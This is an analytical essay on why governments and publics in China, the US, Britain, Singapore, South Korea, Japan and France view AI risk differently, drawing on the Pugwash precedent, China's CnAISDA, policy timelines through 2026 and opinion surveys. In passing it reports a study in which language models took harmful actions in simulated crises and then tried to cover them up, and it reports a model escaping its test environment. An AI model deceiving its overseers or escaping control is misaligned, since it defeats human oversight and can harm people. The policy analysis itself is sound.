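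Even the Soviet government's distrust may have helped. It had hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and monitored the Soviet delegation, which included a KGB agent. Soviet leaders noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference.

It's still possible that the scientists changed nothing. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. One is that Soviet advisers had already concluded that missile defences would not work, so leaders gave up very little by limiting them. The other is that many in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology, and leaders needed the scientists' argument to give it up. There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Soviet leaders.

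Scientists can also influence a decision without determining it. Suppose Soviet leaders had a 60% chance of accepting limits without the scientists and an 80% chance with them. Out of 100 cases with the scientists involved, 80 would end in a treaty, but 60 of those treaties would have happened anyway. The scientists would be responsible for only the other 20, or one treaty in four.

Soviet centralisation may have helped disarmament advocates influence policy. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that an international community of these advocates had considerable success in Moscow in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing. After 1989 they were freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting the government to adopt them. A closed government gives outsiders few ways in, but an adviser who convinces the right person can change national policy. If China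 works the same way, a few well-placed professors could matter more than the lack of a movement.

### From signatures to an institute

China has such professors. Andrew Yao is its only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre at Tsinghua University, where Yao and Xue also work.

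*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how these four and others created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The table lists the experts' steps alongside the government's.

| Date | Experts | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fu leads work on principles for safe and controllable AI | |
| 2021 | Xue chairs an advisory body that drafts ethical norms | The science ministry publishes the norms, which call for AI to stay under human control |
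| May 2023 | Zeng and others sign a statement that puts extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war | |
| October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists sign a joint letter in Oxford on uncontrolled AI | Beijing launches its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | | A vice minister attends the Bletchley summit, and China signs its declaration |
| July 2024 | Yao warns a Shanghai conference that AI could eliminate humanity | The Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety |
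| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | A vice premier attends the Paris summit as Xi's special representative |

The 2021 norms show that Xue and his Chinese colleagues were already using the idea of human control, so foreign scientists did not introduce it to Beijing in 2023. But foreign contacts brought invitations to major international forums, which made AI safety look like a serious subject for policy.

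The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which grew out of the Oxford meeting, resemble Pugwash most closely. Participants have issued several joint warnings about AI that goes rogue or falls into the wrong hands. Yao, one of the main conveners, also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Xue and Western scientists that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". These scientists clearly share a belief about what could go wrong, as Haas's theory requires.

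The idea of a Chinese institute gained momentum in June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it at a conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA settled the contest by including most of the contenders, so the government could send a united group abroad without choosing among them. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

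### Traces in Chinese policy and research

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind that newsletter, belongs to the network it reports on. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Concordia AI also held a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where the speakers included Xue, Yoshua Bengio and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Its newsletter records some clear signs that foreign warnings reached Chinese institutions. For example, researchers at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and an IDAIS meeting in Venice when they explained the first AI Safety Governance Framework. But the framework was already out, so the quotation doesn't show that IDAIS influenced it.

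The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 are better evidence of borrowing. CAICT asked the companies how they assess risks, and referred them to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitments also resemble those that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May, although the Seoul version puts more emphasis on defining how much risk is too much. The Chinese companies therefore adopted most of the idea but played down the part most likely to stop them from releasing a model.

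Chinese scientists also produce their own evidence, and officials in Beijing have less reason to discount it than an American company's warnings. In March 2025 a team that included the vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua published results from 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models made decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

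Progress has been uneven since then. In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that, according to Concordia AI's monitoring platform, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July Concordia AI published its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September.

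### Reports for countries without laboratories

Most governments have no scientist like Andrew Yao and no frontier laboratory to question. The International AI Safety Report is partly for them, and it lets an official in Nairobi read the same summary of the evidence as one in London. Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, and about 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, nominated members of its advisory panel.

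In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second channel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality, so at least 34 must come from outside the United States, China and Britain. The panel summarises research but does not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Neither body is quite an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members do not all hold the same belief about the danger. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. A minister could accurately cite that passage to support either extensive action or none.

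The examples of France and India suggest that contact with this network is not enough to spread concern. Worry that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control had inspired the first AI safety institutes. France and India both signed the Bletchley declaration and announced their own institutes in January 2025, but according to Singer and colleagues, neither government mentioned that worry at the time.

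### Diplomacy, foreign money and other causes

Beijing may simply find these scientists useful abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. In June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The association's website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

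A government can host scientists for show and still learn from them, as Soviet leaders may have done, but China's history with Pugwash is less encouraging. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Chinese government kept political control of its delegation and used it to pursue state interests. China also tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Delegates under that much control can deliver their government's messages abroad without bringing many ideas back. Yao seems to have more freedom, since he gave one of his bleakest warnings at a conference in Shanghai, though many foreigners attend it.

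Foreign funding and organisers can also make scientists look like agents of another country. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks said it served Western imperialism. The 2023 statement on extinction was published by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and an American non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises IDAIS. A Chinese official who already suspects that safety warnings serve the United States could cite both as evidence.

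Other events might have moved officials even without the scientists. ChatGPT appeared six months before the extinction statement, and Beijing launched its governance initiative a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. On 25 February 2025, about two weeks after CnAISDA's launch, the Chinese government released a new emergency plan that listed AI safety alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Two weeks is too short a time to rewrite a national emergency plan, although CnAISDA's members could have given advice earlier as individuals.

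Singer and colleagues see a possible sign of the group's influence in the official summary of Xi's speech that April, which called for risk warnings and emergency response. Those are standard terms in Chinese disaster planning, so the emergency plan explains their use at least as well.

### What would show influence

Haas calls the method for testing such claims "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers identify the experts, find out what they believe, trace whom they advised and when, and ask what officials would have done without their advice. They also compare governments the experts reached with those they did not, before, during and after the experts were active.

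Private records would help most. Evangelista, who worked in Moscow archives, considered a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group especially valuable. But the group's head was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group, so he had reason to exaggerate its achievements. Similar Chinese records will probably stay closed for decades.

Similar wording in public documents can wrongly suggest that one led to another. In February 2024, a Chinese technical document warned developers about deception and self-copying. In March, scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines against AI that copies itself without human approval or deceives its makers. The document came out first, so it was not a result of that agreement.

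A burdensome rule that does nothing for China's image abroad would be more convincing. Suppose CnAISDA's members proposed that developers test every advanced model for resistance to shutdown, and the government then required DeepSeek and Alibaba to do so, with no approaching summit or recent accident to explain the decision. That would be strong evidence that the scientists had changed policy. If the government adopted the same rule after a Chinese model escaped, the escape would be the simpler explanation, even if officials copied the text from a draft that Xue or Yao had given them years before.

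## Whether government positions changed too fast for culture or ideology to explain

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety. The next day China's vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious danger that people ignore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes the remark in its collection of Chinese statements. Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, and American films, religion and habits of regulation hardly changed in that time.

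Culture, ideology, regulatory tradition and national wealth change over decades, so they cannot by themselves explain a sudden change in a government's position. Elections, accidents, new models and shifts in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing can change it within weeks. The timing of the changes in the United States and Britain fits these faster causes better. China's stated position has changed much less, so the slower causes are more plausible there.

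Culture changes slowly, as a rough calculation shows. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, in an adult population of some 265 million, so after fifteen months new adults make up about 2% of the total. Even if every one of them disagreed about AI with the person they replaced, national opinion would move by only about two points. Older people can change their minds too, but when millions do so within a year, they are probably reacting to something recent.

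### The record since 2023

In November 2023 the three governments held similar positions. All of them signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration, which acknowledged "unintended issues of control" in advanced AI. Their cultures and traditions differed as much then as they do now.

| Date | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2023 | Biden orders developers to report safety tests | Rishi Sunak hosts the Bletchley summit | Ambassador Zhang Jun tells the UN that people must be able to stop AI |
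| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that AI must not control nuclear weapons | | As for the United States |
| January–February 2025 | Trump revokes the order; Vice President JD Vance plays down safety in Paris | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Ding warns against reckless competition |
| May 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces talks with China on AI | | The foreign ministry confirms them |
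| July 2026 | | Andy Burnham takes office | Xi calls for measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects new guardrails, agrees to a dialogue with Xi and signs a voluntary accord with six companies | | Xi says at the White House that AI must stay under human control |
| November 2026 | Trump accepts some guardrails but opposes global rules | Burnham warns of a tipping point | Xi repeats his point about human control in Shenzhen |

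An empty cell doesn't mean a government was silent. The Chinese column also relies heavily on MIRI, which chose statements that show a willingness to cooperate.

### The American reversal

The 2024 election best explains the revocation of Biden's order, which was predictable because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. Most of the other explanations can account for the revocation only in hindsight.

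AI models improved a great deal while Biden's order was in force, yet Washington revoked it. If more capable models make governments more worried, Washington should have tightened it instead. The leading laboratories stayed where they were, so distance from them cannot have caused the reversal. A permissive tradition of regulation fits the revocation but not the order itself, which Biden signed under the same tradition.

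But elections can turn a small change in opinion into a reversal of policy. Trump lost the popular vote by about 4.5 points in 2020 and won it by about 1.5 in 2024. Slow cultural drift could have contributed to that six-point swing, and so indirectly to the end of Biden's AI order. But AI was a minor issue in 2024, so attitudes to something else, such as government or immigration, would have to have drifted. The new AI policy would then be a side effect of American culture, and would not show that Americans had become less afraid of AI.

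### A new name in London

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance played down safety at the Paris summit. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives the previous July, which helps explain this. But Labour had already been in office for seven months, and the timing suggests that ministers also wanted to stay close to Trump. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, which China signed. In June the Trump administration also took "safety" out of its own institute's name.

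The British institute's work changed less than its name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Someone who looked only at the name would have concluded that British concern had fallen, but the institute's spending does not support that conclusion.

Burnham belongs to the same party as the ministers who renamed the institute, so party affiliation can't explain why he sounds so much more alarmed. He took office in the month of the Hugging Face breach, and his advisers blamed progress in "recent months" in their letter. More capable models are therefore the most likely cause, though a new leader with a different temperament could have had much the same effect.

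Sunak's decisions in 2023 probably mattered too, because they gave Burnham an institute that could test advanced models and tell him what it found. Such institutions change more slowly than the news but much faster than a culture. They can also outlast the politicians who create them, and the British institute has lasted through two changes of prime minister.

### More senior speakers in Beijing

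Chinese officials have asked for much the same things since 2023. In July of that year, Zhang told the UN Security Council that countries needed ways to warn of and respond to AI risks, and should test systems throughout their life cycle. In Shanghai three years later, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI.

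The main change is that more senior officials now give the warning. An ambassador warned of AI beyond human control in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 the premier and then Xi were doing so. Ding spoke in Davos between those dates, but he warned of competition among countries rather than a runaway system.

Leaders have consistently asked for human control of AI, and slow causes such as culture and ideology would predict that kind of stability. But the Marxist theory of productive forces would predict that leaders stay calm about AI. The party's long preoccupation with keeping control of technology fits their position better.

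China's stable position is also weaker evidence for slow-changing causes like culture or ideology than it looks. Xi has led the party since 2012, so China has not had the kind of leadership change that reversed American policy. A new leader in Beijing might reverse the official position just as quickly.

Several fast-moving causes could explain why higher-ranking people took up the subject. Chinese models were catching up with American ones, and Claude Mythos had escaped from its test environment three months before Xi spoke. Scientists such as the founders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to Britain's institute, may also have persuaded junior officials first, with the concern then rising through the ranks. These all happened around the same time, so the dates can't show which of them was responsible.

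### From "hoax" to dialogue

American officials began talking to China about AI four months before Trump called the danger a hoax. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would agree on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). The Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks fix theirs, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The arrival of a more capable model therefore explains the talks well, although Bessent was describing the danger of misuse, not loss of control. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

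The signals in September were much harder to reconcile. On the 13th Trump warned against slowing AI down but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). By the next day he was saying the country needed only a smart president (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On the 16th Axios published Bessent's view that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

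Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

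The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials nevertheless listed an "artificial intelligence dialogue" among the summit's eight results, alongside tariff cuts and exchanges of giant pandas. Their list appeared in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement from Chinese state media carried by the Los Angeles Times.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it does not contradict Trump's rejection of new rules two weeks earlier. But his signing it suggests that he saw some need for caution, or at least some political benefit in looking cautious.

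In November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and could work with Democrats on them. He still opposed any regulation that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The election explains this change of tone better than a slow cause such as culture or ideology. But the change was smaller than it sounds, because Trump had already left room for some guardrails in September. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not make clear how far he would go.

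On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Biden's order had required developers to report such tests, so the administration was preparing to discuss with China a practice it no longer required by law at home.

### Did rivalry produce the talks?

Bessent thought the talks were possible only because America was ahead, and said in May that he doubted they would take place if China had the same lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

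If either account were right, the talks should have depended on the gap between the two countries' models. That gap seems to have narrowed until about July and then widened again, but the talks went ahead throughout.

Biden's government held talks with China on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Biden and Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, so neither an election nor a president's opinion of AI easily explains why both wanted these agreements.

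A more likely explanation is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and would both suffer if a machine's mistake started a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. That would be a passive loss of control, and a government could fear it without believing AI might rebel.

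### Do slow causes set the range?

Someone who thinks slow-changing causes such as culture and tradition explain the differences can accept all these dates and reply that those causes set limits within which governments move. An invented example illustrates this, with stated concern scored from 0 to 10.

| | Before an accident | Just after it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A, with a permissive tradition | 2 | 5 | 3 |
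| Government B, with a precautionary tradition | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The accident explains every change in the table, but tradition keeps B four points above A throughout. A researcher who looked only at the changes would miss that effect. If the reply is right, real governments should keep roughly the same ranking as their levels of concern rise and fall.

The relative positions of the American and British governments changed within about three years. In late 2023 the American government was acting at least as firmly as the British one, because Biden legally required developers to report safety tests while Sunak relied on their promises. By November 2026 the British prime minister was warning of a tipping point, while the American president was calling AI "almost completely good".

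If American culture and regulatory tradition allow for both Biden's order and Trump's "hoax" remark, they rule out hardly anything. American politicians who share that background also differ just as widely at any one time. Within days of Trump's speech in Shenzhen, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

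The reply works better for the remedies governments choose. Neither Biden nor Trump proposed giving an international body power over American laboratories. Chinese leaders have consistently wanted the UN involved and have not asked their own developers to slow down. British governments of both parties have relied on testing models and have not passed a broad AI law. These habits lasted through every recorded change in position, which suggests that tradition limits what a government will do about AI much more than it limits how much worry the government expresses.

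Slow-changing causes such as culture and ideology could also affect how strongly a government reacts to news. All three governments heard about the Hugging Face breach, but only Trump later called the danger a hoax. He differs from Burnham and Xi in temperament, party and financial interests as well as nationality, and three governments are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

### Belief or diplomacy?

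A more serious objection is that the record shows what governments say, not what they believe. If speeches are mostly diplomacy, stated positions could change quickly while the beliefs shaped by culture or ideology stay the same. We could then learn nothing about the causes of perceived risk from when positions changed.

The audiences give this objection some support. Zhang spoke at the UN, Ding in Davos and Xi at an international conference in Shanghai. Xi addressed his September and November remarks about human control to Trump. All three speakers had reason to present China as a responsible power.

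Trump's remarks also varied with his audience. He made one of his "hoax" comments by speakerphone to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare what the same person told the same audience at different times. Bessent spoke to CNBC during the May summit and again after the November one. In May he talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. In November he said the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). His subject had moved from misuse towards human control,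 but he was describing two different meetings, so his own opinion may not have changed.

Actions are better evidence than speeches. Biden's order imposed duties on companies, and Trump removed them. In China, Framework 2.0 contains practical advice on loss of control and was written mainly for a domestic audience, so it is hard to dismiss the subject as something meant for foreigners. But the framework is voluntary, so Chinese leaders have not yet sacrificed much to back up what they say.

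### Moves that would separate the readings

Future decisions could make the causes easier to tell apart, especially if they are costly or happen when only one likely cause has changed.

| Later move | Reading it would support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs a binding AI safety law with Democrats in 2027, without another major accident | Elections | The country and president are the same, but Congress has changed |
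| A Republican successor to Trump restores compulsory safety tests as models improve | Capability | The party is the same, but the models are stronger |
| A new accident alarms several governments, and they keep the same order through later changes of leader | Slow causes that set a range | News changes the level of concern but not the differences between countries |
| Beijing tells Washington that a Chinese model has escaped control | Genuine concern | The admission would damage China's prestige and help its rival |
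| Both governments keep praising human control but never agree on what counts as an incident | Diplomacy | The words cost nothing and bind nobody |

An escape by a Chinese model would be the most useful of these events, because Beijing could no longer treat loss of control as an American failure. Strict new tests for Chinese companies would then suggest that Beijing fears AI, while censorship of the story would suggest that its concern is regime security.

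Some evidence may come much sooner. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they put their understanding on military AI in writing, each government would find it harder to back out quietly. If they don't, that would fit the diplomatic reading, although it could also mean that officials failed to agree on which military decisions count as major.

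## Comparing countries that share some traits and differ in others

The timing of events can show what influenced a government, but explaining why Singaporeans are more hopeful about AI than Americans in the same year requires comparing countries. These comparisons suggest that wealth and form of government explain the public mood less well than the big polls imply, and that laboratories and safety advocates influence officials more than they influence voters. The comparisons reveal much less about the fear of losing control.

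### Why the United States and China are not enough

In China, 84% of people say they are excited by products that use AI, compared with 38% in the United States, according to Stanford figures in Developments Today's *A widening global split over artificial intelligence*. The United States is richer than China, democratic, more individualist and not Marxist, and it has a much larger AI safety community. Wealth alone or Marxism alone could account for the whole 46-point gap, so comparing only these two countries can't show how much each difference matters.

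Whether China seems more or less fearful of AI than other countries depends on the question. Morning Consult asked people in 19 countries whether AI was a threat to their own country. Americans had the second-highest score and Chinese people the second-lowest, according to *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though the wording may have encouraged Chinese respondents to sound confident about China. Ipsos had earlier asked people in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. An average of 27% said it was, and the shares in China, India and Indonesia were well above that, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023).

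People in those three countries may agree more readily with whatever a pollster suggests. But the question about rogue AI is closer to loss of control than a question about exciting products is, and the answers to it don't suggest that the Chinese public is unusually calm.

### What a pair can show

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the "method of difference", in which a researcher compares two cases that are alike in everything except one possible cause to see whether the outcome differs too. No two countries are that similar, so comparing two countries is more useful for weakening an explanation than for confirming one. If two rich countries have opposite views of AI, wealth alone cannot determine those views, but it might still have an effect that some other difference hides.

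Three surveys cover most of the countries compared here. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* before the Bletchley summit. It surveyed about 1,100 people online in each of nine countries in October 2023. Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) is useful because it also measured how cheerful people were in general. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) gives net trust in ChatGPT, which is the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't.

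| | US | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common view of AI, 2023 | More risks | More benefits | More benefits | More risks | More risks | More risks |
| Net trust in ChatGPT, 2026 | +18 | No figure | +47 | +21 | +11 | +20 |
| Expect a better year personally in 2026 | 66% | 67% | 65% | 44% | 58% | 41% |
| Say 2025 was a bad year for their country | 68% | 45% | 85% | 55% | 76% | 85% |

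### Singapore and the United States

Singapore is as rich as the United States and has many office workers, so the economic view predicts a worried public. But in the 2023 survey, it was one of three places where people more often saw benefits than risks. General optimism doesn't explain this, since Singaporeans were no more optimistic than Americans about their own year ahead.

*Wealthy nations fear AI, but Singapore embraces it*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that Singaporeans trust their government to manage disruption from AI through retraining, regulation and financial support. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Since 2024, Singapore has also given every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 of credit for retraining courses.

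Although Singaporeans trust their government, 76% of them expected AI to eliminate many jobs in their country, the joint highest share among the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey. The share was the same in Indonesia, where people also trust their government. If trust and retraining matter, it must be because they make job losses seem easier to bear, not less likely.

They seem even less likely to reduce fear of losing control. A course in data analysis might help a bank clerk who has lost their job, but it would do nothing about a runaway system built in California. The Business Times also cites a 2025 survey by a Singaporean think tank in which people had little confidence in the United States or China to oversee AI. Those two countries host nearly all the frontier laboratories, so Singaporeans who worried about runaway AI would have to rely on governments they distrust. In the 2023 survey,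 76% of Singaporeans wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, the same share as in Britain. Their government has also shown some interest in the problem. In April 2025 it hosted a conference whose report, the Singapore Consensus, made control one of three priorities for safety research.

Comparing Singapore with the United States counts against wealth as an explanation of the public mood. It also weakens the idea that English-language films and news spread fear, because Singapore's schools teach in English. But one party has governed the city-state since 1959, and its press is more restrained than America's, so Singaporeans may hear less criticism of the state's plans for AI.

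### South Korea and mainland China

Taiwan would be the closest match for mainland China, since most people in both speak Mandarin and the two share much of their history, but none of the three surveys in the table included it. Its attitudes to AI would also be hard to interpret, because Taiwan fears invasion by China and makes most of the world's advanced chips.

South Korea shares a Confucian heritage with China, and in both countries the state drove rapid industrialisation within living memory. But South Korea is a rich democracy, an American ally and strongly anti-communist. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 publics, South Koreans were the least likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. This suggests that a public can be less wary than Americans without authoritarian rule or Marxism. Still, 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, according to New Space Economy's *What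 Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

South Korea is also a good test of the trust explanation from Singapore. Pew Research Center ran its survey between January and April 2025, after the president had declared martial law in December 2024 and parliament had impeached him. A court removed him in early April. In the Ipsos survey that autumn, South Koreans tied with the French for the gloomiest view of their country's year. Confidence in the government of the day therefore probably doesn't explain their calm about AI, though people can despise a president and still trust the civil service.

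Shared culture and a shared experience of fast growth could each explain the attitudes in these two countries, and we can't tell which does by comparing them. The cultural explanation also has a problem, because about a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, and Christians should be more wary of intelligent machines if religious beliefs about human uniqueness matter.

South Koreans also take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In 2023, 56% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the highest share in the nine countries, even though they more often saw benefits than risks. A person can think a danger is unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. South Korea's government is also both hopeful and cautious. It hosted the second AI safety summit in May 2024, and since January 2026 a law meant to promote AI has also imposed safety duties on developers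 of the largest models. China's policy also combines hope and caution, under a very different regime.

### Britain and France

Britain and France are both old democracies and about equally rich. Their publics are also about equally aware of AI, so differences in awareness don't distort the comparison as they do between rich and poor countries. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech*, a study by English, Posthofen and colleagues for the polling company YouGov, found that 65% of the British and 66% of the French said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI. About a quarter of people in each country used it in their personal lives every week.

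Britain has Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and one of the world's densest AI safety communities. France has a smaller safety community and Mistral, a strong developer but well behind the frontier. France's best-known AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

The British and French publics differ little in their views of AI. The British are more negative about its effect on society, with a net score of −23 against −13 in France, but the French are slightly more negative about its effect on the economy, at −14 against −10. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* suggests a clearer divide, but the French were the more negative of the two in the Public First poll reported by GZERO Media. Few people in either country see AI as a likely cause of human extinction. When YouGov asked people in nine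 Western countries to pick up to three likely causes, between 9% and 16% in each chose robots or AI, on average one point below the share who chose the death of the bees.

The two governments differed much more in how they ran their summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain focused on the most capable models, and the declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to jobs, innovation, culture and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

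| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Dangers of the most advanced models | Access, investment and practical uses |
| Britain | Host; signed | Refused to sign |
| France | Signed | Host; signed |

The meetings were fifteen months apart, with an American election in between, so the difference in hosts cannot explain the whole change. Britain's government complained that the Paris text neglected hard questions of national security, but its refusal to sign was not only about safety. Public First notes that after founding their safety institute, British policymakers became eager to use AI in services such as the National Health Service.

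But France was already less keen on restraint than Britain in the month of the Bletchley summit. It signed the declaration, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect young European companies. Comparing the two countries supports the explanations based on laboratories, safety communities and scientific networks, as long as these are meant to explain the views of officials and not the public. The comparison counts heavily against regulatory tradition as an explanation, because France has had the precautionary principle in its constitution since 2005 and Britain has no such clause. The main rival explanation is that France wants to catch up, since a government that hopes to build a national champion has good reason to play down the dangers.

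### Japan

Surveys in Japan show little alarm about AI but also little enthusiasm, which is evidence against the idea that friendly robots in fiction make people welcome AI. In the Ipsos survey, 46% of Japanese people expected AI to eliminate many jobs, the lowest share among the 30 countries, where the average was 67%. Japan also scored low for a rich country on Morning Consult's measure of fear. Yet in 2023 the Japanese more often saw risks than benefits, as Americans did, and their net trust in ChatGPT is close to the American and French figures and less than half of South Korea's.

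Among people in nine countries, the Japanese were also the least likely to want independent tests of powerful AI (59%) or to support a government-backed safety institute (51%). People who avoid taking a position in surveys will agree neither that AI is frightening nor that safeguards are needed, so part of Japan's apparent calm may be caution in answering.

Population decline could explain the figure on jobs better than the popularity of Astro Boy does. In the same Ipsos survey, 74% of Japanese people expected their country's population to fall, and a country running short of workers has less to fear from machines that replace them. In South Korea, 73% expected a fall, so people there have a similar reason to worry less.

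### The explanations side by side

The table shows whether each explanation predicts what the surveys and official positions suggest. The first four rows cover the public, which counts as worried if it leans towards seeing more risk than benefit. The other rows cover how much the government has stressed loss of control, as of late 2026 for the United States, China and Britain and at the Paris summit for France. Singapore, South Korea and Japan have dashes in those rows because hosting a conference or passing a law is weak evidence of what officials fear.

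| Explanation | US | China | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National wealth | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Stories and culture | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Marxist ideology | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Authoritarian rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Closeness to laboratories | No | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
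| Suspicion of the leading country | No | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| Regulatory tradition | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | No | No |
| AI safety community | No | No | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific networks | No | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | No |

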